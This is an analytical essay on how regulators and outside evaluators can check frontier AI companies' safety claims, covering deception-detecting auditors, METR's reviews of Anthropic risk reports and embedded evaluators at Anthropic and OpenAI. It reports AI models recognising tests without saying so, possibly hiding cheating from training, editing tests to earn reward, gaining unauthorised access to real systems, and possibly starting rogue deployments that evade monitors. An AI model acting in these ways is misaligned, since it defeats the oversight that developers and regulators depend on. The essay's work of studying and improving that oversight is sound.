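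A regulator who can't get internal access could therefore make up much of the difference by asking for more transcripts, though how much depends on the model. Auditors that saw only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model, so a rule based on one model may fail on another.

With all the transcripts and layers available, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to 0.67 on new kinds, such as pretending not to know something when a user had stated a harmful purpose. On one new kind, it was close to chance for two of the models. Extra transcripts often lowered the scores on new kinds of lie slightly, probably because the auditor had learned features specific to one kind of lie instead of what lies have in common. An auditor looking for deception in a real company would not know in advance what form it might take.

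The experiment also made the auditor's task easier in other ways. The researchers could train the auditor on examples already labelled as honest or dishonest, which real auditors rarely have. The small classifiers used artificial data with only five inputs. The study did not vary access to documents or logs, which Goyal and colleagues mention as possible extensions, so it provides no evidence about how much a release approval or an incident log would have helped.

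### Systems that recognise a test

Unlike a sepsis model, a frontier model can often distinguish a test from ordinary use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

The failure-rate limit then applies only to situations that look like tests. If a model passed 3,000 tests but suspected a test in 96% of them, it passed only 120 without suspecting anything. Those 120 support a failure rate below about 2.5%, rather than the 0.1% that all 3,000 would support. This is the cautious reading, since a model may suspect a test and behave as it otherwise would. After earlier tests found no spontaneous sabotage of safety research, the AI Security Institute could not rule out that awareness of the test had changed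 the models' behaviour.

Outputs alone may not reveal that a model suspects it is being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Anthropic looks for this awareness with tools that read a model's internal activity. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that these tools linked it to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, but complains that Anthropic gave little or no indication of how much it changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

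Models don't always behave better in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared safety tests at OpenAI with similar decisions in real use, and all six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, and a false description moved them in the opposite direction from a true one. A regulator therefore can't correct for test recognition by assuming that models behave worse in real use.

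A regulator could make the same comparison with a random sample of logs from ordinary use, and trust the tests less if the two failure rates differ widely. But logs record only situations that have already come up. If a model has never had the chance to copy its own weights, a million log entries without a failure provide little evidence about whether it would.

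## Judging a risk assessment from documents alone

When logs can't show whether a model would do something like copy its own weights, its developer has to argue the point from indirect evidence, usually in a risk report or a safety case. A regulator may receive only that document, but can still check whether the evidence in it supports the conclusion.

### Checking one claim

Suppose a software company lets an AI agent write code on its internal network. The company tells a regulator that the agent is very unlikely to leak customers' data, and gives three pieces of evidence:

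- The agent leaked nothing in 400 test tasks that gave it fake customer records and an open internet connection.
- The firewall allows the agent to connect to only 12 approved addresses. Staff tried 50 times to send files elsewhere, and the firewall blocked every attempt.
- A second AI model, which monitors the logs of the agent's work, has raised no alarms in six months.

A reviewer could check the claim in six steps.

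1. List the claims. "Very unlikely to leak" combines two claims: that the agent rarely tries to leak data, and that the company would stop or notice an attempt. The reviewer also notes that "very unlikely" comes with no number and no period.
2. Find the evidence for each claim. The tests support the first claim, while the firewall and the monitor support the second. Any claim without evidence is a gap.
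3. Ask whether each result could have come out otherwise. The agent could have leaked the fake records, and the firewall could have let a file through, so both results are informative. The monitor's silence fails this step. Nobody has tested the monitor on a log that contains a leak, and a monitor that couldn't recognise leaks would have been just as quiet.
4. Look for alternatives that the company left out. The agent may have behaved well because it recognised the tests. One of the approved addresses may be a public code-sharing site, where the agent could post data without the firewall blocking it.
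5. Compare the document with independent records. The company reports that the monitor read 8,200 work sessions, but the cloud provider billed for 9,000. The company has to explain the other 800.
6. State what would change the conclusion. The company could plant fake leaks in the logs and count how many the monitor catches.

Suppose the monitor were tested with planted leaks, caught 90% of them, and never raised a false alarm. If it had read every session, six months with no alarms would be ten times as likely without a leak as with one. With 800 sessions unread, its chance of catching a leak falls to about 82%, and six months with no alarms is only five or six times as likely without a leak. Until somebody runs this test, the reviewer should give the lack of alarms no weight.

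The reviewer would then report that the company has supported a narrower claim than the one it made. The narrower claim is that the firewall blocks unapproved addresses and the agent rarely leaks data in situations like the tests, though 400 test runs without a leak can't rule out a leak rate of one task in 130. None of this shows that the agent has ever leaked anything, and the company's original claim may still be true.

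### Cases built from many claims

A real safety case combines many such claims. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) distinguish three kinds of argument that developers typically use: that the model lacks the skill to do serious harm (inability), that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model had the skill (control), and that the model is unlikely to try (alignment).

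The reviewer needs to know whether the conclusion requires every claim to be true or just one. If a case needs four independent claims to be true and each has a 90% chance, the chance that all four are true is only 66%. A backup safeguard, by contrast, reduces the risk. If harm occurs only when two safeguards both fail, and each fails one time in ten, the chance of harm is 1%, provided they fail independently. If the same trick defeats both, the chance is 10%.

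The section on misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight numbered claims. Misalignment means roughly that a model has goals its developer did not intend. One claim is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere without Anthropic's knowledge is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four arguments, based on its earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of its current models, and tests of their alignment. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on combining them.

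The arguments in a risk assessment strengthen each other only if they would go wrong for different reasons. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. That would weaken the evidence from the alignment tests, and also the argument from earlier models if Anthropic had judged those models with similar tests.

Numbered claims are much easier to check than general reassurance, but a claim that something is "somewhat unlikely" is still hard to prove wrong. The AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because companies don't make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI.

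### How bank supervisors read model files

Bank supervisors have long judged models largely from paperwork. A bank may use hundreds of models to set credit limits or estimate losses, and examiners can't rebuild them all. Instead, they read the bank's inventory of models, its validation reports, and its records of who questioned a model and what changed as a result.

American practice grew out of SR 11-7, guidance issued in 2011 by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The agencies told banks to have people independent of a model's developers validate it, and to review every model at least once a year. The documentation had to be detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it worked and what its limits were.

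In April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps its central idea, "effective challenge". This means critical analysis by experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough influence to get it changed. Validation still has three parts:

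- Conceptual soundness: whether the design, assumptions and data make sense.
- Outcomes analysis: whether the model's outputs match what later happened.
- Ongoing monitoring: whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change.

Validation normally comes before a model's first use. If a bank can't wait, the guidance advises it to tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use. A bank that buys a model may not receive the seller's code or data, but it should still find out how the model was designed and check its results. An employer that buys a hiring tool could do the same.

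In other ways the new guidance is weaker. The agencies aim it mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and exclude generative AI and AI agents because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". According to the accounting firm KPMG (2026), the agencies plan to ask for information about such models. The guidance also defines model risk by its financial consequences, so it is of little use for assessing harms that fall only on customers.

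Bank examiners have less power to act on poor validation records than they used to. Under the old guidance, they could respond to a missing or superficial validation report with a "matter requiring attention", a written finding that the bank's board had to see corrected. If the bank didn't fix the problem, they could begin formal enforcement. Under the new guidance, examiners can't criticise a bank just for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice, but an examiner who finds an empty file now has to show why the gap endangers the bank. The agencies also withdrew the OCC's handbook booklet on model risk, as the law firm Orrick (2026) notes in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks*.

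A risk model can also be wrong when its file is complete. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives, which are bets on whether borrowers will repay. The bank's own investigation found that a spreadsheet behind a new risk model had divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which probably halved the volatility it measured. The bank's internal reviewers had approved the model, so someone who read only the approval would not have learned that the model was wrong.

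Bank examiners can eventually spot a bad credit model through outcomes analysis, because borrowers repay or default within a few years. Reviewers of frontier AI often can't check a developer's estimate of catastrophic risk this way, because the outcomes that would test it may never come, or may come too late.

### METR's pilot review in 2025

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the closest equivalent for frontier AI. METR first reviewed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which defines sabotage as harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report concluded that this risk from the company's models was very low but "not fully negligible".

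In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked whether Anthropic had given enough information about each main claim, whether its reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed with the claim. Keeping these questions separate let METR accept a conclusion while criticising the argument for it. It mostly agreed, for example, that Claude Opus 4 was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals, but found significant weaknesses in Anthropic's reasoning.

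Several of METR's criticisms concerned evidence that was almost certain to turn out as it did, or that had little to do with the claim. Anthropic had cited how easily Opus 4 could be tricked into breaking its rules as a sign of limited ability. METR thought this was barely evidence of how well the model could handle complex tasks. Anthropic's auditors had also found a hidden fault that researchers had planted in a model. METR replied that the fault was broad and easy to trigger, so finding it was weak evidence that the auditors would find a subtle one.

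Another dispute was about whether training had taught the model to hide its cheating, since Anthropic had penalised the cheating it caught. As training went on, cheating in the model's code and mentions of cheating in its written reasoning fell at about the same rate. Anthropic argued that the mentions would have fallen faster if the model had been learning to hide its cheating. METR thought it was unclear what rates to expect from such a model. If that is unclear, the observed rates can't rule out deception.

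Besides publishing the report, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text, an internal team's critique, and sample data from its alignment tests. It also completed a checklist of assumptions that METR wanted to rely on. In one answer, Anthropic indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. This mattered because a model that is penalized for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out, and its reasoning would then look harmless even if the intentions remained. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

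A careful reader of the documents could easily have missed this error, because a false statement may not contradict anything else in them. METR also wanted to question employees who had not seen the company's answers, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. It found no substantial inconsistencies between that employee's account and the answers, but it could not directly verify other material, such as Anthropic's estimates of how much computing had gone into each model.

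The review also improved the report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed three and nine. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

### METR's review of October 2026

In May 2026, METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's February report on the risk that its models could automate research and development. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that the risk was very low.

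The review published on 20 October 2026 is a better test of what documents alone can show. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the August report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions. METR made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but kept its conclusions.

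METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. METR based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the safeguards or the alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

These conclusions are compatible, because a misaligned model may still lack the skill to cause a catastrophe. But METR agrees that the risk is low mostly because it judges the model incapable of causing one, and that argument weakens as models become more capable. A regulator who quoted only "the risk is low" would leave out why that might soon change.

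METR had access to the unredacted report, and examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version could have followed every step of the argument and still overestimated the safeguards.

The 2025 reviewers could correct a mistaken answer by asking about it, but reviewers who see only a report have to take many such statements on trust. More access can also change some of a reviewer's conclusions. METR drew on extensive internal data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

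Anthropic didn't use its veto, but the veto still matters because readers would never see a review that a company had blocked. If companies can veto reviews, the published ones may be more favourable than the full set. A reviewer could reduce this problem by announcing each review before starting it, so that outsiders would notice if one never appeared.

### Scoring written safety policies

Companies' published policies are easier to compare than their risk reports. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, the researchers gave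 a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so anyone can check their judgment against the text.

The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54% overall and 75% on governance, where the median was 20%. Companies could therefore improve a great deal by adopting practices that competitors had already written down.

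Independent oversight was largely absent. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was also zero, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail. Outside auditors had few firm commitments to check, because the frameworks often used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development. Some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why.

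Stelling and colleagues accept that the benchmark may be too demanding for such a young field. The benchmark also comes from earlier work by some of the same researchers, and other experts might weight the criteria differently.

Stelling and colleagues scored only the text, so a high score is no evidence that a company follows its policy. They list this among their limitations. The hospital's rule that every failed test needs a signed waiver would get the same score whether or not the director had signed W-31. A low score doesn't prove bad practice either, since a company may take precautions it hasn't promised in public.

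Vague policies can make a company's compliance look better. A promise only to "consider" a pause is hard to break, whereas a breach would be easy to see if the company had promised to pause above a stated threshold. A regulator that counted only breaches would therefore reward companies for promising less. Regulators should judge the strength of a promise separately from the evidence that the company kept it, such as dated test results and release decisions.

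### Finding what the author left out

Reviewers can find contradictions, unsupported claims and missing explanations in a document. An event that nobody recorded is much harder to find, especially if the document is otherwise consistent.

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by using an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts.

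Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident, from January. The earlier search had missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, and staff found the incident after noticing these transcripts in August while gathering files to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found no further incidents as severe.

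Readers of the July announcement could not have discovered the fourth incident, because Anthropic didn't yet know about it, but they could have asked how the company knew that the 141,000 transcripts were all the relevant ones. Reviewers should ask the same question whenever a company says it found no incidents, or no others. METR had made a related recommendation in its 2025 review, that Anthropic put more effort into recording incidents and sharing them with reviewers.

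If the company can't show that its search was complete, the reviewer should mark the claim as unsupported and name the missing record, such as a full list of test runs from the team that operates the servers. A regulator with limited staff can then use these gaps to decide which logs to open and which employees to question.

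## Giving outside assessors the access of an employee

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. Embedded evaluators who find a gap in a risk report can check the logs or ask an engineer the same day, while other reviewers usually have to write to the company and wait for an answer. In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to host embedded evaluators. METR had already worked inside both companies by then, and its reports describe what it gained and the conditions it accepted in return.

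### What evaluators gain by working inside

GovAI, an AI governance research centre, defines an embedded assessment as one in which outsiders can use a developer's internal systems, read its documents and talk to its staff, usually in its offices. Most outside testing so far has consisted of sending queries to a model through an interface. Testers can learn this way whether a model will try to switch off a monitor, but not whether the monitor covers every agent that staff run or whether anybody reads its alarms.

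An assessor on the premises can also follow a lead more easily. A remote assessment usually depends on a list of material agreed in advance, so an assessor who finds an odd result in one file may have to negotiate for access to another. In the hospital example, the lapse showed up in the file only after a patient came to harm. An outsider who spent a few nights on the surgical wards might have seen nurses skipping the hand checks before then.

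Working on site can also benefit the company, because sensitive material stays on its own machines. But GovAI concedes that embedded evaluators will come across secrets they were not looking for. It suggests requiring evaluators to wait before joining a competitor, in addition to the usual controls for inspections.

In the first trial, in March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. This is the most direct evidence so far that an embedded evaluator can find faults a company has missed. But nobody tried to find the same faults from outside, so the trial doesn't show how much working in Anthropic's office helped.

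GovAI wants embedded evaluators to examine at least how a company monitors its internal agents, the permissions and security controls that restrict those agents, and the alignment of its models. It also wants them to work continuously, so they can check whether a fix still works after the company changes its systems.

### Why testing the finished model comes too late

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only a model's final checkpoint, the version saved at the end of training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

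Staff may use a model internally long before its release. If the model is misaligned, it could interfere with the training of its successor during that time, and a test at release would come too late to prevent this. Apollo adds that an evaluator with access only to the model can't examine the controls around it, and that the model may recognise that it is being tested. Records from earlier in training may show how the model behaved before it learned to recognise tests.

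Apollo Research therefore wants third parties to carry out "training-run assessments", studying the versions of the model saved during training, the tasks and rewards used, and how the developer responded to warning signs. For example, a coding model might discover halfway through training that it can get full marks by editing the tests instead of fixing the program, and the edits might disappear from the logs once the developer starts penalising them. As with the cheating that Anthropic penalised, the model may have stopped or may have learned to hide it. An evaluator with only the final model might see good behaviour in either case, but one who had also read the training records would know to check whether the model still edits tests.

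Apollo is right about the timing, but this doesn't prove that an embedded evaluator would have prevented the incident. OpenAI's own staff had at least as much access and did not prevent it. Apollo also has a commercial interest in the argument, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains that Apollo generally charges its clients a market rate. Apollo refuses pay that depends on the result and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company away from that company's evaluation.

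### Claims that evaluators can try to disprove

An evaluator with an employee's access but no specific question could spend months reading without reaching a conclusion. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising the work around the developer's safety claims, which evaluators would try to verify or falsify. It warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

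The principles concern "scheming", in which a model covertly works against its developer. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence:

- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developer's controls.
- Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
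- The model never attempted subversion while staff were using it internally.
- The developer would detect reasoning that led towards subversion.

These claims are useful because an evaluator can say what evidence would contradict them. A training task that rewarded the model for evading a monitor would contradict the first. One logged attempt would contradict the third. No sample of clean logs could prove the third, because an attempt might be in a log that nobody read.

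The claim about detection is worth checking early because the evidence for the other claims partly depends on it. If a model can plan subversion without leaving readable signs, clean tests and logs are much less reassuring. An evaluator could plant examples of reasoning about subversion in the logs and count how many the monitors catch, as with the planted leaks in the software company's case.

Apollo's list partly addresses Cotra's complaint that companies don't make standardised claims that anyone could check. But Cotra also points out that when developers report results on alignment benchmarks, outsiders can't tell whether training just taught the models to game the benchmarks. Even if a developer stated all four claims clearly, evaluators might have no reliable way to tell whether the second is true.

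### Three assessments by METR

METR led three assessments in 2026 that gave it unusual access. The first involved four companies and was mostly remote. In the other two, researchers worked inside the developer.

| | Pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Investigation at OpenAI | Assessment at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 16 February to 16 March | Three visits between 29 July and 16 August | 12 August to 29 October |
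| Question | Could internal AI agents start operating without permission, and how well could they resist attempts to stop them? | Seven agreed questions about one incident | How fast is the company improving its models, and how much does AI contribute? |
| Access | The most capable internal models, with their raw reasoning; non-public information about capabilities, internal use and monitoring | About 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning; more than 70,000 messages and files; conversations with staff; no queries to the main model involved | Data on training, computing power, benchmark scores, headcount and AI use; about 15 interviews; the private risk report |
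| What the company could keep from the public | Any non-public information about itself, or the fact that it had taken part | Any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms | Any non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had made redactions |

Because the questions differed so much, the cases aren't a controlled comparison of levels of access. A better answer in one case could be due to an easier question, more time or a more helpful company.

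### The pilot with four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered how each company was using AI internally, whether or not the company was about to release a model. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on which non-public facts METR could disclose, and then wrote the public report. METR asked whether internal agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust.

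The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR had needed approval for some earlier reports, so this made METR more independent. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

In return, METR let any company leave silently until the company approved the disclosure of its information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company started and dropped out. The right to leave could also affect the assessment of companies that stayed, because METR knew that a company unhappy with its private report could withdraw its information.

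METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with companies influenced the silent exit and its fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies, though these would have helped a regulator decide which company to inspect first.

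METR stands by its conclusions and said the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation by Wijk and colleagues after the Hugging Face incident was supposed to last two days, but it grew because the researchers complained about their data. After their first report, OpenAI invited them back so that it could clarify how it had put the datasets together and they could run more experiments. Their second report noted that the material was incomplete, and OpenAI then invited them again and supplied a fuller set of transcripts.

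The extra visits also corrected a mistake. The researchers had assumed that a label used throughout the records referred to a phase of a project, but on their third visit they learned that it was an agent's name. This had not been obvious to three experts from the records alone, and a reviewer who gets only one delivery of files may never discover such a misreading.

OpenAI defined the period under investigation, and the agreed scope left out earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation and its planned remedies. The researchers could describe what the agents had done, but they could not judge whether OpenAI had responded well. They also could not check the company's own report, which they did not see before publication. A regulator would probably care most about OpenAI's response, since it affects whether something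 similar could happen again.

The researchers could not query the main model, which was another serious limit. A transcript records what a model did once. An investigator who can query the model can change one detail of the situation, run it again many times and see whether the behaviour changes. GovAI adds that they had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data, so they had to rely on what OpenAI collected for them.

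The three researchers also had far too much to read in six days. At ten minutes each, 1,300 transcripts would take one person about 27 eight-hour days, and the team had only 18 between them. The transcripts were extremely long, and some contained text that agents had altered. The researchers delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, within the range that Brundage and colleagues estimated for an entire audit at their lowest level. An evaluator without such credits might have been unable to analyse the same transcripts.

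OpenAI limited the public report to thirty verbatim excerpts of the models' reasoning, while the private version had more than a hundred. The researchers paraphrased other excerpts. They acknowledged that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents had affected their judgment during editing and redaction, but they stood by their answers.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

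METR's third assessment was much larger. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for more than eleven weeks, or roughly 28 person-weeks. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but was very unsure.

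Access to unreleased models made it easier to tell whether AI progress had lastingly sped up. The main published measure, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores, shows progress since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who saw only the public models could have explained the same period as a single jump, with no lasting change in the rate of progress. The internal models make that explanation much harder to defend.

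The published evidence is still weaker than METR's conclusion might suggest. Other reasonable ways of analysing the index gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. A reader with only these numbers could believe that progress had barely sped up. METR had also seen data on training and computing power, and forecasts for a future model. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers.

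That is a legitimate reason, especially for anyone who thinks AI development is already moving too fast. But readers have to rely on METR's judgment about evidence they can't see. METR acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other experts might have favoured different ones. Cotra, who works at METR, had argued in September that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgment. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get a report at all, and suggested that Congress subpoena the full version.

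METR also found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of that report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

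The public sentence was true if the central estimate was right, since 1.97 is less than two, but readers could not have told from it how close to two the estimate was. This matters because METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. However, METR could have found the discrepancy by reading the private report in its own office, so this part of the result supports sharing unredacted documents more than embedding people.

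METR's May review of the same section of an earlier risk report offers a rough comparison. METR criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had cited as evidence, partly for its small sample and the way it framed its questions, and concluded that the results showed little about the overall risk. The material METR had in May was enough to show that Anthropic's argument was weak, but by November METR could make its own estimate. Deeper access probably explains much of the improvement, although METR also had more time and the models had changed.

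It is hard to tell how freely METR could have published a conclusion that Anthropic disliked. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited the researchers while preparing to sell shares to the public. But during the assessment Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for the industry to slow down, so a finding of rapid acceleration supported the company's position. METR also published criticism of the August report, which is better evidence of its independence because the criticism was plainly unwelcome.

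### Six evaluators at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced a continuing arrangement with METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment, space in Anthropic's offices and access to its internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) says they can publish their conclusions about safety without a company veto. Anthropic can still require some redactions. Anthropic did have a veto over the document review that METR published five days later, so the terms need checking for each report.

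Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company hopes evaluators will come to understand its systems as well as its own staff do. Anthropic is working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with Accenture, whose work it funds directly. It has also held early discussions with others, including Hugging Face.

AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It asks companies to give evaluators the same access as highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties, and to let them talk to staff one-on-one. It also calls for several evaluation organisations with different expertise inside each company, and for evaluators to be protected from retaliatory lawsuits and loss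 of funding. Another condition, which Accenture doesn't appear to meet, is that evaluators have no other significant business with the company.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Goodfire is a company that studies how models work internally, and Transluce is a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that assessors receive access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. These can include saved versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers. OpenAI calls this a first phase, focused on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use.

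METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for doing well.) METR can set its own priorities within that run and sample saved versions of the model, its attempts at tasks and the monitoring records. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitors, of a kind METR proposed in October.

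Goodfire will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, but it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. METR, by contrast, says its purpose is to inform the public.

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to examine four claims about subversion. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "scoped rules of access" and says it is essential that Apollo has the right to explain the limits of its work in public. OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be redacted, but it cannot ask for a finding to be redacted just because it is unfavourable.

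The rule on conversations is more restrictive. Apollo can't publish information based on what employees said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been off for a week, Apollo would need to find the gap in the logs or get OpenAI to confirm it before publishing. This protects OpenAI from rumour and misunderstanding, but it also gives the company some control over a kind of evidence that embedded evaluators are supposed to add. Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, which is a useful safeguard, but readers may not learn what it was.

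Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose good partners and welcomes the agreements, but argues that they fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's 12 September pledge to give evaluators employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. According to Mowshowitz, former OpenAI safety researchers also found the conditions unacceptable. He hopes the pilot will lead to the broader access Altman promised.

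The criticism seems right, though limited access can suit a well-defined question and OpenAI's assessors may learn a great deal. An employee-like arrangement starts from a presumption of access. Under GovAI's proposal, for example, a developer would have to give evaluators anything they ask for unless it had a specific reason to refuse, and it would have to share that reason. Under OpenAI's terms, evaluators get what the company has agreed they need. If METR's work on the largest training run suggested that a smaller run had gone wrong, METR would have to negotiate for access to the smaller run. The word "towards" in Apollo's title also indicates that the pilot falls short of full embedding.

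### Capture, dependence and the lack of legal force

When Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, he compared them to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison, arguing that METR lacks independence and staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges thinks METR might have to withdraw for conflicts of interest if it were held to the rules for financial auditors.

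Embedding could strengthen these ties, which is the "cultural capture" that Lilian Edwards warned of. METR has published criticism of Anthropic, which suggests that the ties have not silenced it, but they may have influenced it in ways that are harder to see. METR has admitted to leaving out some unflattering claims and to giving way on some redactions, and outsiders have only its word that none of these mattered much. A second embedded organisation that was free to disagree in public would help.

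A company that disliked METR's findings could withdraw access and free computing, and a company that disliked Apollo's findings could also stop paying Apollo.

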